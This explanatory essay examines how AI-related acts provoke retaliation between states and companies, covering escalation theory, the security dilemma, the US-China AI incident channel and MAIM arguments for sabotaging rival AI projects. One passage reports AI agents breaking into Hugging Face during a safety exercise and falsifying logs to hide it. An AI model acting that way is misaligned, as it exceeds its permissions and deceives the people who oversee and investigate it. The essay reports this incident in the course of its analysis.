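# How AI-Enabled Actions Provoke Retaliation Between States or Companies, and How That Risk Is Forecast and Judged

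## What it means to provoke a response

In July 2026, US officials accused Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, of copying an American firm's AI model and said Chinese companies could face sanctions for such copying. China's commerce ministry called this "AI hegemonism" and threatened countermeasures, according to NDTV's *China Accuses US Of "AI Hegemonism" Amid Row Over Copied Models*.

Cold War strategists studying nuclear crises developed much of the vocabulary used to discuss whether one side in such a quarrel provoked the other. The provoker is the party whose act prompts a hostile reaction, and the responder is the party that reacts. Neither word implies fault, and the two sides can swap roles within a single dispute. American officials regard the copying as the provoking act and sanctions as the response. The Chinese government regards the threat of sanctions as the provoking act and its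 own "countermeasures" as the response. Governments use that word for almost any retaliation, while lawyers use it more narrowly.

### Escalation and Kahn's ladder

A conflict escalates when it becomes more intense or spreads. Greater intensity, such as the use of a new type of weapon or an attack on a new type of target, is vertical escalation. A spread to new territory, participants or fields, such as trade or cyberspace, is horizontal escalation. *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study by Forrest Morgan and four colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, adds that the change must cross a threshold that at least one participant considers significant. So not every extra bomb or tariff counts, and the two sides may disagree about whether a conflict has escalated. In Bosnia in 1995, NATO planners chose cruise missiles for one air-defence target for purely practical reasons, but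 Serbian leaders saw the choice as a major escalation.

The vertical and horizontal labels often apply to the same act. In March 2026, after American and Israeli strikes on Iran, Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* describes this as the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size. The attack was vertical escalation because the type of target was new, and horizontal because the target was in countries other than the two that had bombed Iran. Morgan and colleagues also note that trade disputes escalate, but they studied confrontations that involve or might involve military force, so their findings apply less certainly to disputes between companies.

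The best-known model of escalation is a ladder, an ordered list of steps from mild dispute to all-out war. The American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn set it out in *On Escalation* (1965), with 44 rungs in seven groups (Georgetown Security Studies Review, 2022). Near the bottom is an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, and at the top is "spasm war", in which a country fires its whole arsenal. The Harvard Crimson's review of the book (1965) counted six thresholds along the ladder. Nuclear weapons are first used at rung fifteen, and the historian Lawrence Freedman, quoted in Prospect, counts almost thirty distinct ways of using them from there on.

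In passages collected by the Hudson Institute, Kahn calls the ladder "a methodological device" for listing a strategist's options, and says that none of the paths from a low-level crisis to all-out war are "necessarily or inexorably to be followed". He thought of a typical escalation as a "competition in risk-taking". Either side could usually win by trying harder if the other did not match the increase, so each holds back mostly because it fears that the other will react or overreact, and much less because of the cost of the step itself. With AI, too, a government that plans a larger training site or a tighter export ban has to consider how its rival will respond, as well as the building costs and lost sales.

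The ladder metaphor has faults, which Kahn discusses in a chapter of his book (reissued as Kahn (2010)). Morgan and colleagues emphasize two of them. Different kinds of steps have no agreed order, so it is unclear, for example, whether trying to kill a nation's leader is more provocative than gravely insulting its religion. A ladder also suggests that each step up is deliberate, though states sometimes escalate without meaning to. Morgan and colleagues prefer the image of people picking their way down a treacherous ravine, with the worst outcome at the bottom. For disputes over AI, the lack of an agreed order is probably the more serious problem. Kahn's ladder has few rungs for purely conventional force, and none that would help a government judge whether wiping a rival's half-trained model is a graver step than cutting off its supply of chips.

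Morgan and colleagues also sort escalation by how it comes about. Escalation is deliberate when a party crosses a threshold more or less knowingly because it expects to gain. In the First World War, Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare, hoping to strangle the British economy, and drew the United States into the war against it. Escalation is inadvertent when a party acts intentionally but doesn't realize that the other side will see the action as escalation. As United Nations forces advanced into North Korea in late 1950, their leaders considered whether China would intervene and decided it would not. China had tried to signal its intention, but too subtly, and then sent in its army. Escalation is accidental when nobody intended the event. German bombers hit London by mistake on 24 August 1940, the Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, and that raid contributed to Germany's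 decision to begin the Blitz.

Each kind of provocation also needs a different remedy. Threats and rewards may deter a deliberate step, but they don't help when a state cannot see the threshold it is about to cross, so somebody has to point it out. A government can guard against accidents only by training and controlling its own forces. In the Korean and London cases, the provoker made a mistake, but the other side responded deliberately. The MIT Center for International Studies makes a related point about war in general, that provocative incidents can escalate a crisis, but few conflicts in history have broken out without policymakers' authorisation.

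### Provocation, aggression, trigger and pretext

Hyun-Binn Cho complained in the dissertation *Tying The Adversary's Hands* (2019) that the study of international relations had no coherent theory of provocation. Writers since the 2010s have used the word in different ways. Todd Hall, in *On Provocation*, reserves it for acts that state actors perceive as intentional and wrongful challenges to their values or goals, and that draw outraged, rash responses. According to *Coercion and provocation*, threats and force should weaken a target's resolve by raising its expected costs, yet they often seem to strengthen it. The article calls this strengthening provocation, offers a theory of it based on reputation and honour, and tests the theory with survey experiments. Cho, Haynes and Yoder (2024), in *Provocation, Bargaining, and War*, put the same effect into a formal model of bargaining and find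 that provocation can make a signal of resolve more credible.

These senses of provocation are too narrow for rivalry over AI. A government may sabotage a competitor's data centre after months of calculation, and it may do so over something it considers dangerous but not wrongful. Provocation here means an act that leads another party to choose a hostile response, whether from anger or from calculation. It has three conditions: the act came first (order), the response would not have happened without it (dependence), and the responder acted because of it (motive).

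The order of events is usually easy to establish. It is harder when a state strikes because it fears a future attack, since the act that came first is then the rival's preparation, and the attack itself may never come. Whether the response depended on the earlier act is a judgement about what would have happened without it, so the answer is often a probability. Motive is the hardest to establish because governments publish only some of their reasons.

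Aggression differs from provocation in that an unjustified attack is aggression however the victim responds. Iraq fired ballistic missiles at Israel during the 1991 Gulf War, and Israel did not respond militarily. A declaration of independence by Taiwan would not be an attack on anyone, but it could provoke Beijing, whose sensitivity to the prospect is one of the standard examples of a threshold that an outsider can know in advance.

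A mere trigger determines when a response happens but explains little else about it. On 19 April 1775, somebody fired a shot on the village green at Lexington, Massachusetts, where British troops and colonial militia faced each other. Neither commander had ordered it, and nobody knows who fired it. The American Revolutionary War began with that shot, but Morgan and colleagues say the shot did not cause it. Another incident would probably have started the war within weeks, so the war probably did not depend on that shot.

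A pretext is a reason that the responder gives but does not act on. Suppose a minister wants to ban a foreign AI model to protect a domestic company, but the law allows a ban only if the foreign firm has broken another firm's terms of use. The foreign firm then breaks a rival's terms by training its model on the rival's outputs, and the minister bans the model on those grounds. The copying came before the ban and made it possible, so the conditions of order and dependence are met. The condition of motive is not met, because the minister acted to protect the domestic company and would have ignored the copying if no competitor had stood to gain from a ban.

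Beijing makes roughly this charge against Washington. The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale". Distillation is the training of one AI model on the answers of another, with or without the owner's consent. Global Times' *China slams US’ planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a July statement in which China's commerce ministry had already spoken of sanctions under "groundless pretexts". After the September accusation, the ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States suppressed Chinese AI firms "under the pretext of targeting distillation", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations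 on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry mainly argued that the United States applies a double standard, saying that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models themselves. If true, this is weak evidence of pretext. It suggests that Washington does not object to copying as such, but a government can sincerely resent the copying of its own firms' models and care little about the copying of anyone else's.

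A leader who falsely claims to have been provoked can also come under public pressure to strike. In *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*, Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022) argue that leaders who invoke a foreign provocation face more public disapproval if they then fail to act toughly, even when the provocation is exaggerated or hypothetical. They draw on two survey experiments and a quasi-experiment, with evidence from China.

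### Retaliation, pre-emption and prevention

A response may be to harm already done or to harm still feared. Retaliation is a harmful act in response to an earlier act, meant to punish it, deter a repetition or restore a balance. The British raid on Berlin in 1940 is an example. Pre-emptive action is taken against an attack that the responder believes is about to happen, while preventive action is taken against a danger that the responder expects later.

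When a state attacks a rival's AI system for breaking into power grids, the attack can be retaliation, pre-emption or prevention. It is retaliation if the rival has blacked out a city and the state wrecks the system's servers in return. It is pre-emption if the state wrecks them because it believes the first blackout will come tonight. It is prevention if the system is still a research project that might work in three years and the state wrecks the laboratory.

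The boundary between the last two can blur, because a state may fear losing its chance to act more than it fears any particular attack. Morgan and colleagues recall a prediction that the political scientist Barry Posen made in the 1980s about a conventional war in Europe. NATO would attack Soviet radars and missile submarines in the ordinary course of such a war. Moscow might then conclude that it would soon be helpless against an American nuclear strike, and use its own nuclear weapons while it could, even if no American strike was on its way. The Prussian statesman Otto von Bismarck likened preventive war to committing suicide for fear of death, a comparison that Kahn repeated in his last book.

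Self-defence is a justification for an act rather than a type of act. Governments claim it for retaliation, pre-emption and prevention, and international law has its own tests for whether the claim is valid.

### Four kinds of AI-enabled act

Three technical terms come up throughout. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. A training run is the computation, often lasting weeks or months, that produces such a model by adjusting its internal numbers to fit large amounts of data. An AI data centre is a facility full of the specialised chips this work needs, with the power and cooling to run them.

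The acts that may provoke a rival fall into four kinds. The first is building capability, for example with a new data centre, a larger training run or a better model. This does no direct harm, but making one side safer can make the other less safe, which theorists call the security dilemma. Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, says in AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) that large data centres are hard to hide. The same report notes that their guards and fences are meant to stop intruders and would not stop a missile.

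Using capability against a rival covers AI-assisted cyberattacks, sabotage and the choice of military targets. Private firms are often involved, willingly or not, because armies store intelligence and targeting data in data centres run by companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as NDTV's *Drone Strikes On Middle East Data Centres Signal Pivot In Next-Gen Warfare* explains.

Governments and companies can deny a rival access to chips, software, cloud services or AI models. A government can do this by law, and a company can do it by closing an account. The US Entity List, a trade blacklist that restricts access to American technology, has been central to Washington's campaign against the telecommunications company Huawei since 2019.

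Ways of taking a rival's technology range from stealing files to distillation, but the parties disagree about how to classify distillation. American officials distinguish ordinary distillation from covert, large-scale extraction, which they call theft. China's commerce ministry calls distillation a neutral and common technique. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains its model's performance, which it credits to its own changes to the architecture.

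An act can belong to two kinds. Sabotaging a rival's training run, for example, uses a capability against the rival and also denies it a model.

### Five test cases

The following cases are invented and simpler than those in the news, so that readers can compare legal and moral standards on the same facts.

A state builds an AI training cluster far bigger than any rival's and says it is for civilian use. A rival can watch the construction by satellite but cannot see what the chips are computing.

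A state secretly sabotages a rival's training run, so weeks of computing produce a faulty model. The rival at first suspects its own engineers made a mistake, but later traces the damage to the state.

A company distils a rival's model, violating the rival's terms of use. The rival is based in another country and asks its own government for help.

A state at war uses military AI to pick out targets and runs it on commercial servers in a country that takes no part in the fighting. Banks and shops use the same servers for their ordinary business.

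A state stages a lawful show of AI capability as bait. It hopes a rival will attack so that it has grounds to hit back.

A case in the Gulf resembles that of the hosted targeting system. Tom's Hardware reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had struck Amazon's site in Bahrain because the company hosts American military work there, and that Amazon declined to comment on the claim. Baiting an adversary is much older than AI. In 1870 Bismarck edited a telegram and used it to spark the Franco-Prussian War, an episode that Inkstick lists among the insults that have helped to start wars. Morgan and colleagues observe that insurgents often goad their enemies into overreacting to win sympathy and recruits. One definition of military provocation, which appears in Al Jundi's *Military Provocations Implications, Objectives & Impact on escalating international tensions*, covers only baiting: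 the use of deceptive tactics to incite an adversary into launching a war. The state in the test case is more scrupulous than that, since its display is lawful and the capability it shows may be real.

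## How a defensive move is read as a threat

A state may build an AI capability only to feel safer and still provoke its rival. This differs from staging a show of the same capability as bait, where the state wants its rival to attack.

### The security dilemma

John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950. States have no world government to protect them, so each must look after itself while guessing what the others intend. When one arms for its own safety, its neighbours cannot rule out that it is preparing an attack. They arm as well, and the first state may end up less safe than before. The historian Herbert Butterfield described the same predicament at about the same time, though he blamed human fear and sin more than the lack of a world government. The dilemma doesn't explain every war. Nazi Germany wanted conquest, so its neighbours could not have kept the peace by proving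 that their armies were purely defensive.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the American political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the security dilemma is more severe under two conditions. The first is that states cannot tell offensive preparations from defensive ones, so even a purely defensive purchase frightens the neighbours. The second is that attacking has the advantage over defending, so a state may lose by waiting to learn its rival's intentions. Jervis called a world in which both conditions hold "doubly dangerous". Leaders' beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage matter as much as the truth. Before 1914, strategists believed that attack had the advantage. This belief, which the war later proved wrong, sharpened the rivalry between Britain and Germany.

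States have great trouble telling offensive uses of AI from defensive ones. A language model that drafts business letters can also summarise intelligence reports, and the companies that build such models supply both kinds of customer. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes how the American developers Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each agreed in late 2024 to provide models for US defence and security work through partner firms. One partner, Scale AI, adapted Meta's general-purpose Llama 3 into "Defence Llama", which it advertised for planning military operations. A Chinese analyst therefore has some reason to count a new American data centre as military capacity, whatever its owner says. Americans reason the same way about China. Generous, Cook and Pruet, of the American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, write in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025)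 that Chinese AI companies and the Chinese military are already tightly integrated.

Inspection would help less with AI than it does with missiles. Inspectors can count missiles, but a trained model is a file that can be copied. An inspector who saw it doing harmless civilian work could not rule out that a copy was running at a military base.

It is less clear that a state gains by attacking first. Generous and colleagues argue that AI makes it cheap to search for weaknesses in a rival's defences. Their example is code-breaking, which may depend on finding a faster way to factorise large numbers. Having a team of mathematicians pursue one long-shot idea might cost a million dollars, while AI systems could generate and test a thousand algorithms for a few hundred dollars, and an attacker needs only one to work. But a defender can use the same tools to find and repair weaknesses in its own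 systems, and Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. A first strike is also less useful when models are easy to copy, because destroying a rival's data centre achieves little if the model survives elsewhere. A half-trained model with no copies is more exposed, which matters for the argument about preventive sabotage.

When states can't tell offence from defence, Jervis considered the security dilemma "very intense" if attack has the advantage and "intense" if defence does. AI rivalry probably falls into one of these two classes, but it isn't clear from the evidence which one. If defence has the advantage, a state can still make itself safer without endangering its rival, for example by repairing its own networks.

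The Los Alamos paper illustrates the dilemma. It recommends a large American effort to discover what threats AI can create, on the grounds that nobody can know without trying. It also favours preparing a wide variety of weapons so that the United States could always answer an attack, though it admits that this could start a destabilising arms race. The purpose is defensive, but a foreign intelligence service that learned of such a programme would see a nuclear weapons laboratory using AI to invent new means of attack. Generous and colleagues are just as suspicious of other countries. They are not reassured by the lack of announced breakthroughs abroad, since any country that made one would keep it secret.

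### How a loss of trust starts a race

A simple game shows how two states that both prefer restraint can end up racing. Each state chooses either to restrain its AI programme or to race, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers are invented, and a higher number means a better outcome for the state choosing.

| The state's choice | The other state restrains | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
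| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Both sides do best if neither races. A side that races alone does slightly worse, because a race is expensive and dangerous even for the winner. A side does worst if it holds back while the other races.

Let p be the probability one state assigns to the other restraining itself. Restraint yields 4 with probability p and 0 otherwise, an average of 4p. Racing yields 3 with probability p and 2 otherwise, an average of 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Restraint is at least as good as racing only if 4p ≥ p + 2, so p must be at least 2/3.

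In the test case, a state builds a giant training cluster and says it is for civilian use. Its rival begins with a trust of 0.8, at which restraint has an expected payoff of 3.2 and racing 2.8, so the rival holds back. The rival then sees the cluster in satellite pictures. It thinks a state that meant to restrain itself would build such a cluster with probability 0.3, and a state that meant to race would do so with probability 0.8. The probability that the state means to restrain itself and builds the cluster is therefore 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the probability that it means to race and builds the cluster is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The rival's trust falls to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.16) = 0.6.

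If the rival thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the builder is peaceful, restraint has an expected value of 2.4 and racing 2.6. The rival therefore races, even though it thinks the builder is probably peaceful. The builder sees this and races too, because it would now get 0 from restraint and 2 from racing. They end up in a race neither wanted, and each gets 2 instead of the 4 it would have had if both had held back.

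Jervis's condition about whether attack or defence has the advantage affects how much trust a state needs before it will show restraint. If good defences raise the payoff of being the only restrained state from 0 to 1, the threshold falls to 1/2, and the rival would have tolerated the cluster. If a first strike becomes more profitable and racing alone pays 3.5, the threshold rises to 0.8, which the rival's trust did not exceed even before the pictures arrived. The difficulty of telling offence from defence affects how much states trust each other. If only aggressive states built giant clusters, a peaceful state could reassure everyone by not building one.

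Real governments can choose how hard to race, and they can talk, change course and watch each other for years. These repeated dealings can rebuild trust, but they also give a suspicious government more incidents to misread.

### Firmness or reassurance

The game assumes that both sides would prefer mutual restraint, as does the theory Jervis called the spiral model. In that model, frightened states take firm measures, which frighten their rivals and lead to conflict. In the deterrence model, the rival is greedy and attacks or races because it sees weakness.

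The rival in the game becomes greedy if its payoff from racing alone is 5. It then does better by racing whatever the other side does, because it gets 5 instead of 4 if the other side holds back and 2 instead of 0 if the other side races. Reassurance is useless against such a rival, and a state that holds back gets 0. A credible threat of sanctions that would lower a lone racer's payoff by 2 changes the rival's choice. It would then get only 3 from racing alone, and would have reason to hold back if its trust that the other side will do the same is at least 2/3.

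The same threat makes racing alone less attractive to a fearful rival, so the trust needed for restraint falls from 2/3 to 2/5. But the threat also looks hostile, which can reduce the rival's trust. If trust falls below 2/5, the threat causes the race it was supposed to prevent. Sanctions that a rival suffers whether or not it races are worse, because they reduce trust and give no reason for restraint. The political scientist Paul Huth argued similarly that the best military deterrence policies make the use of force less attractive to a rival without making peace less attractive.

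American officials have tried to combine firmness with reassurance. In early December 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said the United States was not "pursuing the strangulation of China" (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). He also insisted on a "favorable balance of power" in the Indo-Pacific. That insistence helps to keep the peace if China is greedy, but if China is fearful, Colby has told it that it must remain the weaker side.

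The best way to tell the models apart is to watch what a rival does after a real concession. A fearful rival should relax and concede something in return, while a greedy one should take the gain and press for more. A state that tries this must be able to survive losing what it concedes. The rival's reaction to firmness is weaker evidence, because a rival that arms after a threat may be frightened or may have planned to arm anyway, and one that backs down may only be waiting.

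China's reaction to new American chip rules shows the difficulty. In November 2026 the United States tightened the limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, and China's commerce ministry warned of unspecified countermeasures. But on 24 November the ministry extended a suspension of its own curbs on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers, as The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports. It could have retaliated simply by letting the suspension lapse. A believer in deterrence could take this restraint as evidence that firmness worked. However, Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, said China was being patient and might still act, depending on how much Chinese companies were hurt. President Xi Jinping also wants calm relations before a party congress in 2027. A few weeks of restraint therefore fit both models. If Washington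 relaxed the rules, it would be more informative to see whether Beijing eased its own controls or demanded more.

### What AI changes between act and response

Before a government responds to an act, it has to find out who carried it out and why, check whether the warning is true, judge whether the act crosses a line, and decide what to do. AI can interfere with each of these steps.

AI can make it harder to tell who carried out an action and why. Generous and colleagues list the loss of confident attribution as one of four ways AI could make deterrence fail, since a would-be attacker holds back only if it thinks it might be caught. AI agents, programs that carry out online tasks on their own, also make intent harder to judge. In 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide this by falsifying logs, according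 to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Investigators depend on such logs. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, points out that if agents got into sensitive Chinese or American systems, it is unclear how one government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Incidents like the Hugging Face break-in are the firmest evidence for any of the dangers discussed here, though none of them set off a conflict between states.

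AI could also improve attribution. Erskine and Miller note that machine learning finds patterns in quantities of data too large for people to search, and investigators could use it to link an intrusion to earlier ones by the same group. Doubt about who attacked can also give a government good reason to wait, though a frightened government may blame its usual enemy.

The faster leaders must respond to a warning, the less time they have to check it. Suppose a real attack comes on one day in 10,000, and a warning system always detects it but also raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Over 10,000 days the system produces about eleven alarms, ten of them false. Leaders who have an hour to compare an alarm with other evidence can dismiss most of the false ones, but if they have only two minutes, they must decide based on an alarm that has a one in eleven chance of being real.

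The Chinese and American militaries both want to act faster. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says China's military has sought to use AI to decide more quickly than its adversaries. OpenAI and the arms company Anduril promised American forces "faster, more accurate decisions in high-pressure situations". Liao says commanders under such pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a computer's output automation bias. Liao concedes that nobody has yet worked out concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or prolongs a war, so the case for this danger rests mostly on reasoning.

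However, AI could give leaders more time. American contractors have reportedly tested systems that predict attacks, according to Erskine and Miller, and a reliable forecast several days ahead would leave time for checking and diplomacy. AI could also compare an alarm with satellite and radar data in seconds, allowing leaders to check it even under a short deadline. Both benefits depend on leaders using the time to verify the warning. A government that trusts a forecast too much may instead use it as grounds for a pre-emptive strike.

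Automated self-defence can remove humans from the decision to respond. Erskine and Miller describe two ways this might start a war in the future: unintended escalation in encounters between uncrewed submarines or aircraft, and automatic replies to cyberattacks. The danger comes from how two systems interact, even though each may look moderate by itself. If each side's system answers every move with one that is 10 per cent stronger, the 25th response will be more than ten times as strong as the first move. In a computer network, that could take seconds.

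Officials can write the rules for an automatic reply in calm conditions and limit it to harmless steps, such as cutting the attacker's connection. Software doesn't feel the outrage that Todd Hall regards as part of provocation. Losing an uncrewed aircraft also puts leaders under less pressure to retaliate than a pilot's death would. These are real advantages if the software stays within its limits, but a state cannot easily show its rival the rules it has written.

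When red lines are unclear, a state or company may cross one without knowing it, as United Nations forces did in Korea in 1950. China and the United States have agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents but haven't published a definition of one. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Governments sometimes leave red lines vague on purpose, because publishing them can encourage a rival to do everything short of crossing them, while a rival that is unsure where they are may be more cautious. This works better when both sides can base their guesses on a long record of earlier crises, which they don't have for AI. AI tools might help a government notice subtle warnings like the one China gave in 1950, but these tools also learn from past cases, and few of those involve AI.

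### The US-China incident channel and other safeguards

On 25 September 2026, at the end of a Washington summit between President Donald Trump and Xi, the White House announced a "communication channel" for AI incidents. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the two countries also set up a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence". InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the White House set no date for the channel to open and did not say which incidents would justify using it or what each side must tell the other.

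The channel still seems to be mainly a plan. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two countries were establishing it so that either could promptly warn the other, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). 世界新聞網's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想* points out that Bessent made no commitment to limit AI itself. A Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave 27 November as the date of the next dialogue. News coverage up to early December does not appear to record whether that meeting took place or whether anyone has used the channel.

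玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, calls for China and the United States to agree on a definition of "major risk", a deadline for reporting, and consequences for failing to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, because it can't warn the other about incidents it doesn't know about. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel between the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

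Even a working channel helps only if the other side believes the messages sent through it. If AI agents from an American company enter a Chinese power grid, the US government can say that it was an accident, but an attacker would say the same. In the game, a message raises trust only if a peaceful state is more likely to send it than a hostile one. A warning sent before the victim notices anything, with records that the victim's engineers can check, comes closer to that standard than a later denial. Such records may also reveal how a company's systems work or where they are weak, so Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

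American companies have agreed to steps that could make such accidents rarer. On 3 December the White House said the signatories of its AI accord, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, would announce by the end of the month a process for internal controls to stop models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways". They are also due to hire an external auditor by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These controls don't amount to the duty to report that Triolo has in mind.

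Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions (Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). A similar agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden in 2024 covered only nuclear weapons. The new understanding does not appear in any written statement. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech site Centrum.cz, reports that China's foreign ministry spoke of keeping AI under human control but mentioned no limits on military systems. It also asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*), so a state that doubts its rival's promise has little more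 reason to trust it than before.

Beijing suspended a military hotline with Washington in August 2022, after the American politician Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, when a misunderstanding would have been most dangerous. The two sides agreed to restore it in November 2023 but have used it little, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Their defence officials held two days of talks on crisis communication in Washington in early November 2026, and a maritime working group met in Shanghai later that month to reduce the risk of unsafe encounters. A memorandum on preventing accidents was still unfinished in early December, and The Korea Times attributes the slow progress to disagreements within the American administration.

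## Why a state might sabotage a rival's AI project

Hotlines and inspections can correct a government's mistake about what its rival is doing today, but they help less when the government worries about how the rival will behave once it is much stronger. A government may know exactly what the rival is building, believe that the rival's present leaders are peaceful, and still decide to attack, because those leaders can't guarantee how their country will use power it doesn't yet have.

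### The commitment problem

Political scientists explain some wars as the result of a commitment problem, which James Fearon set out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) and Robert Powell developed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). War destroys things that both sides value, so both would usually prefer some peaceful division of the disputed goods to fighting. But if one side is growing stronger, the division has to hold after the balance of power has shifted. The rising state can promise to be generous later, but no court or police force can make it keep the promise. The declining state may therefore fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

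Suppose two states are dividing the revenue from a disputed region, worth 100 in each of two periods. They can share it peacefully or fight a war that costs each of them 20 and gives the winner all the revenue from then on. One state is declining, so it would win a war now with probability 0.7 but a war in the second period with probability only 0.1. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120 to it. In peace, it can get at most 100 in the first period. The rising state can keep everything in the second period, because a war then would be worth 0.1 × 100 − 20 = −10 to the declining state, which therefore cannot credibly threaten to fight. Peace is worth at most 100 to the declining state, less than the 120 it expects from fighting now, so it fights.

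The rising state also loses from the war, getting only 0.3 × 200 − 20 = 40. It would do better to give up all of the first period and 30 of the second, leaving itself with 70 and its rival with 130. Both would gain from that bargain, but once the second period arrives, the rising state has no reason to hand over the 30.

If the declining state's later chance of winning is 0.5, a war in the second period would be worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 to it, so the rising state has to leave it 30 to avoid that war. Peace can now give the declining state up to 130, so it doesn't fight. The tipping point in this example is a later chance of 0.4, so a fall from 0.7 to 0.5 doesn't lead to war, but a fall to 0.3 does. A slow or modest decline is compatible with peace, but a large shift that happens too fast for the two sides to adjust risks war.

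In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, considers how the United States might reassure China before building superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks). The United States could train its models never to help overthrow a foreign government, and to block any attempt to build a successor without that rule. Delaney doubts that it would go so far, and he finds it hard to imagine any promise that would still bind a country too strong for others to pressure. China would also have the problem of checking that every copy of the model had the rule.

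He does suggest that the problem might be milder than in the example, which assumes that the rising state takes everything it can. A country with a decisive advantage could still decide that crushing a rival is not worth it, because it would lose trade, divert resources from its own growth and perhaps run some risk of a nuclear attack on its cities.

The example also includes only two options, peace and war. Sabotage is a third, which aims to stop the shift in power itself and may take far fewer lives and resources than a war. A declining state may therefore sabotage a rival that it would never have invaded.

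### The argument for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) makes the best-known argument about such sabotage. The paper, by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, claims that states will hold back from a bid for AI dominance because their rivals would sabotage it. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the Cold War, when each nuclear power expected to be destroyed if it attacked the other.

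Their first premise is that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival. A country that had it alone could develop new weapons faster than others could respond, and might find a way to disable their nuclear forces. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully wouldn't reassure Russia, which is the commitment problem again. A promise offers even less protection against a loss of control, because a government can't guarantee the behaviour of a system it doesn't control.

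*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a small lead could become decisive through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. A company that ran huge numbers of these AI researchers at machine speed might turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close.

The second premise is that rivals can see the project coming. Frontier training takes place in enormous data centres that give off a lot of heat, and Hendrycks and Khoja consider security at most AI companies lax enough for a capable foreign intelligence service to get in. The third is that rivals can disable the project by corrupting its software, striking its buildings or cutting off its advanced chips, which depend on a few fragile supply chains. The last is that a government aware of all this will not make the bid, because it would lose the project and might start a war.

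The possible attacks escalate from espionage to secret sabotage, open cyberattacks, and physical strikes on data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes methods ranging from "covert operations that degrade training runs" to physical damage, in a passage quoted by *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The secret sabotage of a training run in the test case is therefore fairly low on this scale. Delaney extends the scale to the assassination of researchers, nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure, and high-altitude nuclear explosions that would wreck electronics across the continental United States. He thinks China is much less likely to use the more severe attacks than the milder ones.

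Hendrycks and his co-authors present MAIM both as a description of how states will behave and as an arrangement that governments should make more stable. They want states to tell each other which projects they would not tolerate, and to agree on an escalation ladder so that an early, limited attack isn't mistaken for the start of a war. They propose building data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill few people. They also propose verifying where chips are and, in time, using AI to help inspect data centres without exposing their secrets. Inspections could also help spare facilities that only run consumer services from attack.

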